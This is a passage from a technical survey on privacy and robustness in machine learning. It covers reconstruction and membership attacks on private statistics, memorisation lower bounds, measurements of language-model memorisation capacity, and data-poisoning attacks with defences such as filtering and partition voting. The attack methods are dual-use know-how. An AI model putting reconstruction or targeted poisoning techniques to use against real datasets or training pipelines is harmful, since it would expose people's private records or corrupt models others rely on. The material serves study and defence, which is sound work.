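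With 1,000 people and answers within 50, the attacker gets at least 800 bits right, but has to ask 2^1000 questions. Dinur and Nissim also found an efficient attack, which uses roughly n questions about random groups and works if the error bound E is well below √n. If a candidate list is wrong about k people, its count for a random group typically differs from the true count by on the order of √k. When k is much larger than E², each question therefore has a good chance of ruling the candidate out, and on the order of n questions are enough to rule out all the bad lists among the 2^n candidates.

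If a million random questions about a million people are each answered correctly to within 10, every list consistent with those answers is almost certain to be wrong about fewer than 6,400 people, or 0.64%. Linear programming can quickly find a similarly accurate list by allowing entries to be fractions between 0 and 1 and rounding them at the end.

The attacker doesn't have to name anyone. Groups such as "people with blue eyes, brown hair and a birthday in August" can be random enough for the attack to work (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks*, 2020). Other questions, such as histogram questions, are safer because a system can answer them with differential privacy and errors well below √n. The US Census Bureau adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census after carrying out a large reconstruction attack in 2018.

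Preventing reconstruction does not guarantee privacy. A system could pick a random half of the people, count only them and double the result. Its errors would typically be no larger than √n. No attacker could learn the bits of the people left out, but the answers could reveal the bits of everyone it picked.

### How many records private averages need

Membership tests can succeed even when the errors are too large for reconstruction. In *Fingerprinting Codes and the Price of Approximate Differential Privacy*, Bun, Ullman and Vadhan (2013) used such a test to show that any differentially private algorithm needs on the order of √d/(γε) records, up to logarithmic factors, to estimate the averages of d yes-or-no attributes to within γ. The bound holds when ε is at most 1 and δ is well below 1/n, where n is the number of records.

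Their proof uses *fingerprinting codes*, which cryptographers invented to trace pirated copies. A distributor hides a different string of bits in each customer's copy. Customers who combine their copies can find and change only the positions where their strings differ, and if the code is well designed, the distributor can identify at least one of them. Bun and colleagues used these strings as the records of a dataset. If all records have the same bit in some position, an accurate average reveals that bit. Rounding the averages therefore produces a "pirated" string, and the tracing procedure uses it to identify a member of the dataset. A code for n customers needs about n² bits, so d attributes require about √d records.

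A simpler proof, which Brown (2026) presents for normally distributed data in *Score Attack and Fingerprinting*, measures the correlation between the output and the records directly. For yes-or-no attributes, suppose each person has an attribute independently with probability p, and write xᵢ = 1 if person i has it and 0 if not. A system publishes an estimate f of p, with a root-mean-square error of at most γ. Let g(p) be the expected value of f. Differentiating g gives

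E[f · Σ(xᵢ − p)] = p(1 − p) · g′(p).

An accurate estimate must rise with p, which it can do only by responding to the records. If we average the correlation over p from 0 to 1 and integrate by parts, we get the integral of (2p − 1)g(p) over that range. This equals 1/6 if g(p) = p, and an error of γ can lower it by at most γ/2.

With d attributes, the attacker uses the score from the membership test for published averages, Σ(fⱼ − pⱼ)(xⱼ − pⱼ), with the estimates f in place of the exact averages. The calculation above shows that members score at least d(1/6 − γ/2)/n on average. Non-members average zero, and their scores typically have a size of at most γ√d/2. If δ is small, differential privacy allows the two averages to differ by at most about 2ε times this size. It follows that

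n ≥ √d · (1/6 − γ/2)/(γε).

A private algorithm with ε = 1 needs at least about 1,170 records to estimate the averages of a million attributes with a typical error of 0.1. Without privacy, 25 records give the same typical error for any number of attributes. If all d averages must be within γ at once, the number of records needed without privacy is only of order log d/γ².

When the averages have to be more precise, sampling noise can demand more records than privacy does. For a typical error of 0.001, the same formula requires about 166,000 records, but sampling noise alone can require 250,000. Privacy therefore increases the required sample size by the largest proportion for rough estimates of many attributes, and adds relatively little when the analyst already needs a very large sample.

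Steinke and Ullman (2015), in *Between Pure and Approximate Differential Privacy*, found the exact order of the number of records required, which is √(d·log(1/δ))/(γε). Adding noise to each average achieves this order. If δ must be zero, the number required rises to order d/(γε). Ignoring constants, that is 10 million records for the example with a typical error of 0.1.

### Why a learner has to fit rare examples

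A classifier can often learn common patterns without depending on any single example, but this is harder for rare cases. Photographs of birds, for instance, show many species in many poses and settings, and most combinations are uncommon. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), Feldman modelled such data as a mixture of subgroups with unknown frequencies. In the simplest case, a learner cannot predict a subgroup's label until it has seen an example from it.

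Some subgroups appear only once in a training set of n examples. If such a subgroup is so rare that it will never appear again, fitting its example's label brings no benefit. But subgroups with a frequency of about 1/n also often appear just once, and ignoring many of them leads to many errors. A learner can't distinguish the two cases from a single example, so it has to fit all of these labels to minimize expected error.

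Feldman proved that a learner's expected test error rises by τ for each training example that is the only one from its subgroup and that the learner fails to fit. Here τ is the expected frequency of a subgroup that appeared once in training. Feldman's main example has n = 50,000 training examples and 50,000 subgroups, and the frequency of the i-th most common subgroup is proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the training examples are then the only ones from their subgroup, and τ is about 0.47/n. With ten equally likely labels, a learner that guesses on these subgroups is wrong 90% of the time, so its error is 0.17 × 0.47 × 0.9, or about 7 percentage points, above the lowest possible error of 15%.

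Feldman calls a label *memorised* if the model is much more likely to predict it when the example is in the training data than when it is not. Differential privacy limits this difference. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, a model that would predict a label correctly 10% of the time without the example can be right at most 27% of the time with it. In the same worked example, every such private learner therefore has an error at least 5.8 points above the optimum. The loss falls mainly on rare subgroups, which helps explain why private training tends to reduce accuracy most for small groups of people.

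A learner should fit the label on an isolated example if that label is more likely to be right than any other, even though some of the labels it fits this way will be wrong.

How much of this carries over to real data depends on how often a rare case can be predicted from more common ones. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) describes it as unclear whether the theorems extend to typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of their features, a benefit that Feldman's model does not include.

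### When a model must store irrelevant details

*When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) constructs tasks in which an accurate model has to store the contents of its training examples, including the irrelevant parts. Feldman's theorem concerns memorising labels, which takes only a few bits per label, so it does not explain why a model would store somebody's address.

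In one task, each example consists of d bits, and the learner must identify which subgroup a new example belongs to. Each subgroup fixes the bits at about √d secret positions, up to a logarithmic factor, and all other bits are random. A single example from a subgroup doesn't reveal which positions are fixed. A new example from the same subgroup matches the old one in only slightly more than half of all positions, and the learner must store a constant fraction of the old example's d bits to detect this small excess reliably. Nearly all the stored bits are irrelevant, but the learner has no way to determine which ones it could discard.

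If there are as many equally common subgroups as training examples, about 37% of the examples are the only ones from their subgroup. A near-optimal model then has to store on the order of nd bits, a constant fraction of the training set. Brown and colleagues also proved that a near-optimal model for a second task, predicting the next bit of a sequence, must contain almost all the information in a large subset of its examples.

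These theorems measure how much information about the training data a model must contain, but they do not show that an attacker can extract it. Brown and colleagues tested extraction by training logistic regression and neural networks on artificial data from the first task. They recovered over 97% of the bits of the isolated examples, on average, by querying the trained classifiers.

The tasks are deliberately difficult because the subgroups are independent, so learning about one doesn't help with another, and the number of subgroups is matched to the number of examples. A learner given the distribution in advance could output the best classifier without storing any training data. With N equally common subgroups, order N·log N examples are enough to make isolated examples unlikely.

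Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, calculated how quickly the amount a learner must memorise falls as it sees more examples of the same subgroup. They considered subgroups with normally distributed examples in d dimensions, spaced so that one example is just enough to recognise the subgroup. With m examples from a subgroup, an accurate classifier has to store on the order of d/m bits about those examples, beyond what it learns about the subgroup itself.

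The proof compares a subgroup's m training examples with a new example from the same subgroup. The training examples are only weakly related to the new one, so each bit of information about them provides at most about m/d bits about it. Classifying the new example accurately requires a constant amount of information about it, so the model must contain on the order of d/m bits about the training examples. A simple method nearly matches this lower bound by averaging the m examples and keeping only about d/m coordinates of the average. It needs fewer coordinates as m grows because each one becomes more reliable.

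In the task with secret fixed positions, the requirement falls much faster, by a factor of about four for each additional example. Going from one example to five therefore reduces it by a factor of about 256, compared with a factor of 5 for the normally distributed subgroups.

### What public data can change

Public data can also reduce the need to use private records. In the example with a million averages, 25 public records from the same population would alone give a typical error of 0.1. A learner with several public examples of a rare subgroup has less need to memorise a private one, though rare subgroups are the most likely to be missing from public data.

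Public data does not remove the limits altogether. *Public-data Assisted Private Stochastic Optimization* (2024) proves lower bounds for learners that have both public and private records, using the correlation between accurate estimates and the data used to compute them.

### How much language models memorise

The theorems do not give the number of bits a real language model stores. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured this in *How much do language models memorize?* by training small models on random strings, which contain no general patterns to learn. They compared the number of bits needed to write down each string with and without using the trained model to compress it. The difference is the amount the model has memorised. As they enlarged the dataset, the total amount memorised rose and then levelled off at the model's capacity, about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each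 parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter.

If the same rate holds for a model with 8 billion parameters, it can memorise about 29 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. One such model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so it could memorise only about 0.002 bits per token, a tiny fraction of its training text. But 29 billion bits are enough to store 72 million strings of 50 characters each, so the low average is weak evidence that a particular address is safe.

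Other experiments give different rates, so the rate evidently depends on the model, the training and the kind of data. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 bits per parameter for another family of small models, using random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) studied adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters added to a pretrained model. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, it measured at least 2.0 bits per adapter parameter. For factual knowledge, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per parameter.

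Morris and colleagues also trained models on ordinary text. They counted information as memorised only if a larger model trained on much more text did not already provide it. Memorisation grew with the dataset until the model's capacity was full, then fell as the model learned more general patterns. They predict from these experiments that most modern language models have too much training data for reliable membership inference on an average text. Theorems by Feldman and colleagues suggest that the remaining memorisation is concentrated in rare material, for which a model has few similar examples.

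These experiments measure how much models can or do memorise, but not how much they need to memorise to be accurate. Measuring that would require training models that are identical except for a limit on memorisation. Comparing the privately trained VaultGemma with Gemma 3 is close to this test, but the models also differ in their data and methods.

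## Learning when a fraction of the training data is corrupted

When an attacker controls a fixed fraction η of the training data, some error usually remains no matter how many examples the learner collects. The size of this error depends on what the attacker can change and what the learner can assume about the clean data.

### What the attacker may corrupt

The standard model with the weakest attacker is *Huber contamination*, from 1964. Each example is a clean draw with probability 1 − η, and otherwise comes from a distribution that the attacker chose before seeing any data. In *malicious noise*, from 1985, the attacker still controls each example with probability η, but can replace it with anything after seeing the earlier examples.

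*PAC learning with nasty noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 2002) defined a stronger attacker who sees the whole sample and then chooses which examples to replace. This *nasty noise* is essentially the poisoning game of the first section, and statisticians call it *strong contamination*.

A nasty attacker can remove chosen examples. Suppose 3% of the training examples show a rare disease and η is 5%. Under Huber contamination or malicious noise, about 95% of the disease examples stay in the data, while a nasty attacker can delete them all. In *total variation contamination*, the attacker can also remove examples, but must choose a new distribution within total variation distance η of the clean one before the sample is drawn.

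### The error that remains with unlimited data

If the clean data come from one of two distributions, P or Q, whose total variation distance TV is at most η/(1 − η), a Huber attacker can make the two cases look identical. The clean examples contribute a density of (1 − η)p under P and (1 − η)q under Q. In each case, the attacker adds examples wherever the other density is higher, until the total density is (1 − η)·max(p, q). These additions make up a fraction (1 − η)·TV of the data, which is at most η, and the attacker can distribute any remaining corrupted examples the same way in both cases.

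By the two-point argument, every estimator is then off by at least half the difference between P and Q in one of the two cases. *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015) turns this into a general lower bound for estimation problems.

Two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means m apart have total variation distance 2Φ(m/2) − 1. By corrupting a fraction η = 5% of the data, an attacker can make them indistinguishable if this distance is at most 0.0526, which corresponds to m = 0.132. No estimator of the mean can therefore guarantee an error below m/2 = 0.066 standard deviations, whatever the sample size.

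With enough data, the median reaches this limit. An attacker shifts the median most by putting every false point on the same side. If the false points all lie far to the right, the median of the corrupted data is the point with 0.5/0.95, or 52.6%, of the clean distribution below it, which is 0.066 standard deviations above the mean.

An attacker who can also remove points can turn both P and Q into their average, which is half as far from each as they are from each other. P and Q can then be 2η apart. The unavoidable error at η = 5% rises to 0.126, about double the figure in the first section, where the attacker altered only one of the two distributions.

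| Corrupted fraction η | Unavoidable error if the attacker only adds points | If the attacker also removes points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.013 | 0.025 |
| 5% | 0.066 | 0.126 |
| 10% | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 25% | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| 40% | 0.97 | 1.28 |
| 49% | 2.06 | 2.33 |

The error grows without limit as η approaches one half, where the attacker can supply a false dataset as large as the real one. *Minimax Rates for Robust Gaussian Mean Estimation Near the Breakdown Point* (2026) extends the lower bounds to this whole range in many dimensions.

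With n examples in d dimensions, sampling noise alone causes an error of about √(d/n). Once n exceeds d/η², which is 400 examples per dimension at η = 5%, corruption causes more error than sampling noise, and further data helps little.

The unavoidable error is larger if the learner knows less about the clean data. Suppose it knows only that the variance is at most 1. A quantity that equals 4.47 with probability 5% and is otherwise 0 has a variance of 0.95 and a mean of 0.22. An attacker can replace the large values with zeros, making it look like a quantity that is always 0, so every estimator is off by at least 0.11 for one of the two. In general, *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) notes, the unavoidable error under this assumption is of order √η. Without a bound on the variance, the rare value and therefore the error could be arbitrarily large.

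### The lowest error in classification

For classification under nasty noise, suppose two classifiers in the class disagree only on one input x*, which occurs with probability 2η. The attacker flips half the labels on x*, so the two labels are equally common whichever classifier is correct. A deterministic rule must give x* a single label, so its error is 2η in one of the two cases.

Under malicious noise, the attacker can fill all the corrupted places with copies of x* that carry the wrong label, although it cannot choose which labels to change. If x* has probability η/(1 − η), its clean copies make up a fraction η of the data, the same as the corrupted copies, so the two labels balance. The best possible error for deterministic rules is therefore η/(1 − η).

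A learner that minimises training error reaches both limits when it has enough data. Under nasty noise, the correct classifier disagrees with at most a fraction η of the corrupted sample, so the learner's classifier does too. At worst, all these disagreements are on genuine examples and the learner's classifier is also wrong on all the original examples that the attacker replaced, which makes its error on the original sample 2η.

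Blanc (2026) showed in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* how much a classifier can reduce its error by randomising its answers. In the nasty-noise example, labelling x* by a fair coin toss gives an error of only η in either case. The table gives the lowest error any learner can guarantee for every class, with the values at η = 5% in brackets.

| Attacker | Deterministic rules | Randomised rules |
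|---|---|---|
| Malicious noise | η/(1 − η) (5.3%) | half as much (2.6%) |
| Nasty noise, input distribution unknown | 2η (10%) | 3η/2 (7.5%) |
| Nasty noise, input distribution known | 2η (10%) | η (5%) |
| Attacker changes labels only | 2η (10%) | η (5%) |

Knowing the input distribution helps because a nasty attacker may delete every example from some region, and only a learner that knows how often inputs from that region should occur can notice the gap. A large enough set of uncorrupted, unlabelled inputs serves the same purpose. Blanc's algorithms need a number of examples proportional to the VC dimension v. They combine majority votes over several classifiers, and Blanc proved that choosing at random between classifiers in the original class is not always enough.

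The limits for deterministic rules depend on a single input that occurs often. Blanc shows that when no input has a substantial probability, as with photographs, a deterministic rule can do about as well as a randomised one.

A learner also needs many more examples as the noise rate approaches the limit. With deterministic rules, a learner cannot achieve a target error of γ once the malicious noise rate reaches γ/(1 + γ). When the noise rate is Δ below this limit, the learner needs at least on the order of γ/Δ² + v/Δ examples, according to *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*. With γ = 10% and v = 10, the limit is a noise rate of 9.1%. Ignoring constants, the formula gives 2,000 examples when the noise rate is one percentage point below the limit and 110,000 when it is a tenth of a point below.

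### Estimating a mean in many dimensions

Suppose the clean data are normally distributed in 10,000 dimensions, with standard deviation 1 in each coordinate. A typical point lies at distance √10,000 = 100 from the mean. An attacker who controls 5% of the data places each false point 1 above the mean in every coordinate. These points are also at distance 100 from the mean, so the learner cannot recognise them by their distance.

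The sample mean shifts by 0.05 in every coordinate, a total distance of 5. Taking the median of each coordinate separately is worse here, because each median shifts by 0.066, as in one dimension, for a total error of 6.6. In general, coordinate-wise medians can err by order η√d.

The best estimators err only by order η in any number of dimensions. One of them, the *Tukey median*, is a centre close to the median of the data in every direction, not just along the coordinate axes. Computing it exactly is NP-hard in general. According to *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019), until 2016 every known efficient estimator could tolerate only a negligible fraction of outliers in high dimensions. Two groups then found practical alternatives. The error of one of these, *filtering*, does not grow with the dimension.

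### Filtering step by step

Filtering works because false points cannot move the mean far without increasing the variance. To shift the mean by s in some direction, a fraction η of the data must lie about s/η away in that direction on average, which adds at least about s²/η to the variance. At η = 5%, a shift of 0.5 requires false points about 10 standard deviations away, which add 5 to a variance that should be 1. False points scattered in random directions may be impossible to detect, but the algorithm can leave them in because their effects mostly cancel out.

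One version of the algorithm works as follows:

1. Compute the sample mean and the covariance matrix, and find the direction in which the data vary most (the matrix's top eigenvector).
2. If the variance in this direction is close to 1, output the sample mean and stop.
3. Otherwise, find the fraction η of points furthest from the sample mean in this direction. Give each a score equal to its squared distance in this direction, and give all other points a score of zero.
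4. Draw a random cutoff between zero and the highest score, remove every point that scores above it, and return to step 1.

In the example, the variance along the attacker's direction is about 476. Along this direction, the clean points lie about 5 from the shifted sample mean, and the false points lie 95 from it on the other side. Only the false points therefore receive positive scores, and the first round removes them without losing any clean data.

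A cleverer attacker mixes false points with the extreme clean ones, so the algorithm has to remove some clean data too. Diakonikolas and Kane show that whenever the variance is clearly too high, false points account for at least half of the total score. Each round therefore removes, on average, at least as many false points as clean ones. With probability at least 2/3, the algorithm removes at most a small multiple of ηn clean points in total. When it stops, no direction has much excess variance, which guarantees that the mean of the remaining points is accurate.

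The error is of order η√log(1/η) in any dimension d, given on the order of d/η² examples from a normal distribution. The factor √log(1/η) arises because a false point is hard to recognise if it lies no further out than the most extreme clean points. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2017), in *Robustly Learning a Gaussian*, removed this factor for an attacker who can only add points. Their method checks many directions at once, because a clean point may be extreme in one direction but is rarely extreme in many perpendicular ones.

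The same idea can protect model training. A single corrupted example can shift the average gradient by any amount, so gradient descent can use a robust estimate of the mean gradient at each step instead. Diakonikolas and Kane describe a faster variant that trains as usual until progress nearly stops, filters the examples by their gradients, and then resumes. The guarantee requires the gradients of the clean examples to have bounded variance.

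*Robust Statistical Estimators with Bounded Empirical Sensitivity* (Iverson, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) proves that if an estimator of a normal mean has optimal accuracy on clean data, an attacker who changes a fraction η of the n examples can move the estimate by at least order η + √(ηd/n), where d is the number of dimensions. With 10,000 dimensions, a million examples and η = 0.1%, the two terms are 0.001 and 0.003. The larger term appears even if the attacker only replaces random examples with fresh, genuine ones.

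### Where efficient algorithms fall short

The factor √log(1/η) appears to be unavoidable for fast algorithms when the attacker can also remove points. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2016) proved in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians* that, under total variation contamination, any statistical-query algorithm with a smaller order of error needs more than polynomial time. Statistical-query algorithms see only approximate averages over the data, so the result is strong evidence but does not cover every possible algorithm.

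Corruption can also increase the number of examples that an efficient algorithm needs. Suppose only k of the d coordinates of the mean are nonzero. Without an attacker, an efficient algorithm needs on the order of k·log d examples for a fixed accuracy. Under Huber contamination, that many are still enough if computation time is unlimited, but known efficient algorithms need on the order of k²·log d, and the same paper gives evidence that this cannot be much improved. For k = 100, that is about 100 times as many examples.

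In *regression*, a learner predicts a number from an input. Diakonikolas and Gao (2026), in *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response*, considered an attacker who sees the data but can change only the numbers to be predicted, not the inputs. More data can then remove the error entirely, even if η stays fixed, because the clean inputs provide extra information. Their evidence suggests that no polynomial-time algorithm can use this advantage. *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* (2026) finds a similar computational gap when the aim is to recover the average of the clean sample.

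### Whether seeing the data helps the attacker

An *adaptive* attacker sees the sample before corrupting it, while an *oblivious* one has to choose the corruption before the sample is drawn. Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2022), in *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries*, give an example in which only the adaptive attacker succeeds. An algorithm checks whether the number of heads in a million tosses of a fair coin is divisible by 100. An adaptive attacker can force either answer by changing at most 50 tosses. An oblivious attacker can make the coin slightly unfair, but this hardly affects the chance that the number of heads is divisible by 100.

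The attack fails if the algorithm collects many more tosses and counts the heads in a random subset, because the attacker does not know which tosses will be counted and so cannot control the remainder. Blanc, Lange and their colleagues conjectured that this defence always works and proved it for attackers who only add examples.

Blanc and Valiant (2026), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, proved this equivalence for all the standard kinds of corruption. Any algorithm that solves a task with n examples against an oblivious attacker works almost as well against the corresponding adaptive attacker when it is run on n examples drawn at random from a larger sample. The larger sample needs at most order n⁴(log D)²/τ⁴ examples, where D is the number of values the attacker can substitute for an example and τ is the permitted change in the success probability.

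For n = 1,000, the factor n⁴ alone is a trillion, so the theorem does not give a practical defence. It does show that, if log D is not too large, keeping a dataset secret cannot turn a task that needs exponentially many examples into one that needs only polynomially many.

Some increase in sample size is unavoidable. Suppose we want to estimate how many equally likely values a distribution has, and there may be up to a million. Repeated values start to appear after about a thousand draws, and their frequency reveals the answer even if an oblivious attacker removes part of the distribution. An adaptive attacker can delete the repeats. Blanc and Valiant prove that the required sample size then grows from about the square root of the number of possible values to about the number itself, ignoring logarithmic factors.

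For the simpler task of deciding which of two known distributions produced the data, *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) shows that the sample sizes needed against oblivious and adaptive attackers are comparable after a small adjustment of the corruption rate. Blanc and Valiant also describe a later counterexample with infinitely many possible values, where a finite sample is enough against an oblivious attacker but no finite sample is enough against an adaptive one.

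### Malicious and nasty noise when computing time is limited

With unlimited computing time, a learner can reach an error of order η under both malicious and nasty noise by minimising training error. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, asked whether the two kinds of noise are also similarly hard for polynomial-time algorithms. The answer depends on whether the learner must work for every input distribution or only for one.

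Malicious noise and nasty noise are essentially equivalent for a learner that has to work for every distribution. An efficient learner with error τ under malicious noise at rate η yields an efficient learner with error about τ(1 − η) + η under nasty noise at the same rate. When τ is η/(1 − η), the best deterministic error under malicious noise, this formula gives exactly 2η.

The proof deals separately with the nasty attacker's two advantages. The attacker can remove examples, but this amounts to changing the input distribution, and the learner works for every distribution. The learner may do badly on the missing inputs, but these have probability at most η. The attacker can also see the whole sample, but random subsampling removes this advantage, by the theorem of Blanc and Valiant.

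For a single known distribution, the first step fails because the learner may not work on the altered distribution. Blanc and colleagues proved that the gap can then be arbitrarily large if *one-way functions* exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and most of cryptography depends on them. For any factor r, there is a class that an efficient algorithm can learn accurately at some malicious noise rate η, but on which no efficient algorithm reaches 51% accuracy under nasty noise at rate η/r.

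In the construction, each classifier contains a secret string of bits, most of them zeros. The labels of some inputs reveal these bits, and the labels of all other inputs look like coin tosses to anyone who does not know the secret. Since the string has few ones, a nasty attacker needs only a few changes to turn every revealed 1 into a 0. The revealed bits are then all zeros whatever the secret was, so the learner can only guess the labels of the other inputs.

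A malicious attacker cannot choose to remove the examples that reveal a 1, but can add copies with the opposite label. The learner then gets both labels for the same bit, which shows that the bit is unreliable. The strings come from an error-correcting code, so the learner can use the remaining bits to produce a short list of possible secrets. It then tests each candidate on the other examples.

The learner succeeds here because it can use contradictions to detect where the attacker has interfered. Many algorithms ignore this information, and their output stays the same when an input is added twice, once with each label. If such an algorithm tolerates malicious noise at rate η, then an efficient learner can tolerate nasty noise at any rate below η/2. The rate halves because a malicious attacker can imitate replacing one example by adding two, one to cancel the original and one to supply the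 false example. Blanc and colleagues do not know of any natural learning problem in which using the contradictions helps.

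## Poisoning aimed at a single prediction

An attacker may care about only one prediction, such as whether a bank's model approves a particular loan. *Targeted* poisoning adds a target to the poisoning game from the first section. A test example (x, y) is drawn at random, and the attacker sees it before replacing up to ηn of the training examples. The attacker wins if the learner, which does not know the target, predicts anything other than y for x. The *targeted error* is the attacker's chance of winning, averaged over samples and targets.

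The previous section's guarantees do not cover this game, because the attacker can corrupt the data differently for each target. Suppose 100 rare inputs have unrelated labels, and each occurs with probability 0.05%. A sample of 100,000 contains about 50 copies of each. With η = 0.1%, the attacker can change 100 examples. An attacker who wants to lower overall accuracy can relabel half the copies of four rare inputs, which leaves the learner guessing on 0.2% of test examples. But an attacker who knows the target can relabel every copy of that one input, whichever of the 100 it is, so a learner that fits its training labels has a targeted error of 5%.

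No learner can get its error below 2.5% here, because the attacker can label every copy of the target 0 or every copy 1. If the learner's prediction follows these labels, the attacker chooses the wrong label. If it does not, the prediction is the same either way and is wrong half the time.

Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, used a similar construction to prove that every learner can have a targeted error of at least vη/32, up to a cap of 1%, even in the realizable case. They also found a learner whose targeted error in that case is at most 42vη. The best possible error is therefore of order vη, compared with order η for attacks on overall accuracy. With v = 10 and η = 0.1%, vη is 1%, but the proved bounds only place the best possible error between 0.03% and 42%.

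### Voting over separate parts of the data

The learner that achieves the upper bound splits the sample into about 7ηn parts, trains a classifier on each and takes a majority vote. With n = 100,000 and η = 0.1%, there are 700 parts of about 143 examples each, and the attacker's 100 changes can affect at most 100 parts. If fewer than a sixth of the classifiers would have been wrong about the target without the attack, fewer than a third are wrong after it, so the vote is still right.

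A good learner trained on 143 clean examples has an expected error of at most v/144, or about 7vη. By Markov's inequality, the chance that a sixth or more of the classifiers are wrong about the same target is at most six times that bound, or about 42vη. Larger parts would make each classifier more accurate, but there would be fewer classifiers, so the attacker would need to change fewer votes.

The vote also provides a certificate for each prediction. Suppose 181 models vote for one label and 60 for another. Each changed example affects only the model trained on its part, so 60 changes can at worst make the vote 121 to 120, which leaves the prediction the same. The certificate is useful even if the defender has only the corrupted data, because the clean data would have led to the same prediction if the attacker changed at most 60 examples.

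Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, describe a practical version called *deep partition aggregation*. It assigns each example to a part by hashing the example's content, so adding or removing one example changes only one part. Replacing an example counts as one removal and one addition, so it can change two parts. A vote of 181 to 60 therefore withstands 60 additions or removals but only 30 replacements.

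### Why deterministic learners fail on noisy labels

The simplest agnostic problem has a single input whose label is 1 with probability p. The training sample is then a series of coin tosses, and the learner has to predict one more toss, which the attacker has already seen.

Suppose the coin is fair, and the learner predicts whichever side came up more often in a million tosses. Without an attack, it is right half the time, and no learner can do better. The number of heads has a standard deviation of only 500, so an attacker who can change 1,000 tosses can make the wrong side more common about 98% of the time. With n tosses, the fraction the attacker needs to change shrinks like 1/√n, so collecting more data makes the attack easier.

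Hanneke and colleagues proved that every deterministic learner has this weakness, up to a logarithmic factor in the number of changes. The learner must predict tails if every toss was tails and heads if every toss was heads, since otherwise it always fails on a coin with two identical sides. The learner's probability of predicting heads therefore goes continuously from 0 to 1 as p rises from 0 to 1, so this probability is exactly one half for some p. For that coin, an inequality of Talagrand's implies that relatively few changes are enough to get either prediction from almost any sample. With a million tosses, 3,800 changes are enough for all but about one sample in a million.

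A deterministic learner can still be useful when the labels have little noise. Hanneke and colleagues found one whose targeted error is at most a constant times the lowest error in the class, plus a term of order vη. They also showed that no deterministic learner can reduce this constant below 2.

### The poisoned-coin argument

Randomised learners avoid this failure. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* proves that they can keep their excess error over the best classifier in the class to order √(vη), up to a logarithmic factor, and that no learner can do better. Ignoring constants, this is 10% when v = 10 and η = 0.1%, ten times the figure for the realizable case. The proved upper bound, 36√(vη)·ln(e/(vη)), is below 100% only if vη is less than about 4 in a million. The theorem therefore shows how the error scales but gives no useful guarantee at ordinary corruption rates.

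Random subsampling, the defence against adaptive attackers in the previous section, also works in the coin example. If the learner picks 1,001 of the million tosses at random and predicts the more common side among them, an attacker who can change 1,000 of the million alters about one selected toss on average. This can change the prediction only if the count is almost tied. For a fair coin, the attack raises the error from 50% to about 52.5%. For any other coin, the excess error stays below 3 percentage points.

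To see why some loss is unavoidable, let F(p) be the probability that a learner predicts heads after seeing clean tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p. By changing a fraction η of a large sample, the attacker can make the coin appear to land heads with probability p − η when the target toss is heads, and p + η when it is tails. The learner's excess error is at least half of F(p + η) − F(p − η).

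A learner can limit this loss by making F rise slowly, but it then has trouble telling a coin that favours heads from one that favours tails. Suppose η = 0.1% and the coins land heads between 47% and 53% of the time. If F(53%) is below 3/4, the learner predicts tails more than a quarter of the time for a coin that favours heads by 6 points, so its excess error is more than 1.5 points even without an attack. The same holds if F(47%) is above 1/4.

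Otherwise F rises by at least 1/2 between 47% and 53%. This range contains 30 intervals of width 2η, so F rises by at least 1/60 in one of them. The attacker causes an excess error of at least 1/120, or 0.8 percentage points, against the coin at the centre of that interval. For general η, the same argument with a range of width about √η gives a loss of order √η.

A class of VC dimension v has v inputs whose labels can behave like tosses of separate coins. If these inputs are equally common, each accounts for 1/v of the sample. An attacker who knows the target and can corrupt a fraction η of the sample can therefore corrupt a fraction vη of the target's labels, so the loss is of order √(vη).

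The attacker has to choose all the coins before seeing the sample. If the coins all had the same probability, the learner could combine their tosses to learn about the target. The proof therefore draws each coin's probability independently from a distribution that is hard for every learner. Half of the distribution's weight lies at the two ends of the range, where learners lose if F rises too slowly. The rest is spread over points in between, where they lose if F rises quickly. Because the distribution takes only finitely many values, some fixed set of coins stays hard for infinitely many sample sizes.

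### Choosing classifiers by their training error

Training on a random subsample works for the coin because a majority vote rarely depends on one toss, but other learners may change their output completely after a few changes to a small sample. The general method in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* instead uses the exponential mechanism from differential privacy, which chooses each classifier with probability proportional to e^(−tL), where L is its training error.

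Changing a fraction η of the examples changes each classifier's training error L by at most η, and so its probability by a factor of at most e^(2tη). A smaller t therefore gives more protection against the attacker but favours accurate classifiers less. For a class of m classifiers, the expected training error exceeds the lowest by at most (ln m)/t. Setting t = √(ln m/η) balances protection and accuracy, making the exponent 2tη and the bound (ln m)/t both about √(η·ln m).

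With 1,000 classifiers and η = 0.01%, t is about 263. The learner is then 14 times less likely to choose a classifier whose training error is one percentage point above the minimum than one with the minimum error. Choosing at random raises the training error by at most 2.6 percentage points on average, and the attacker can change the probability of any answer by at most 2.6 percentage points.

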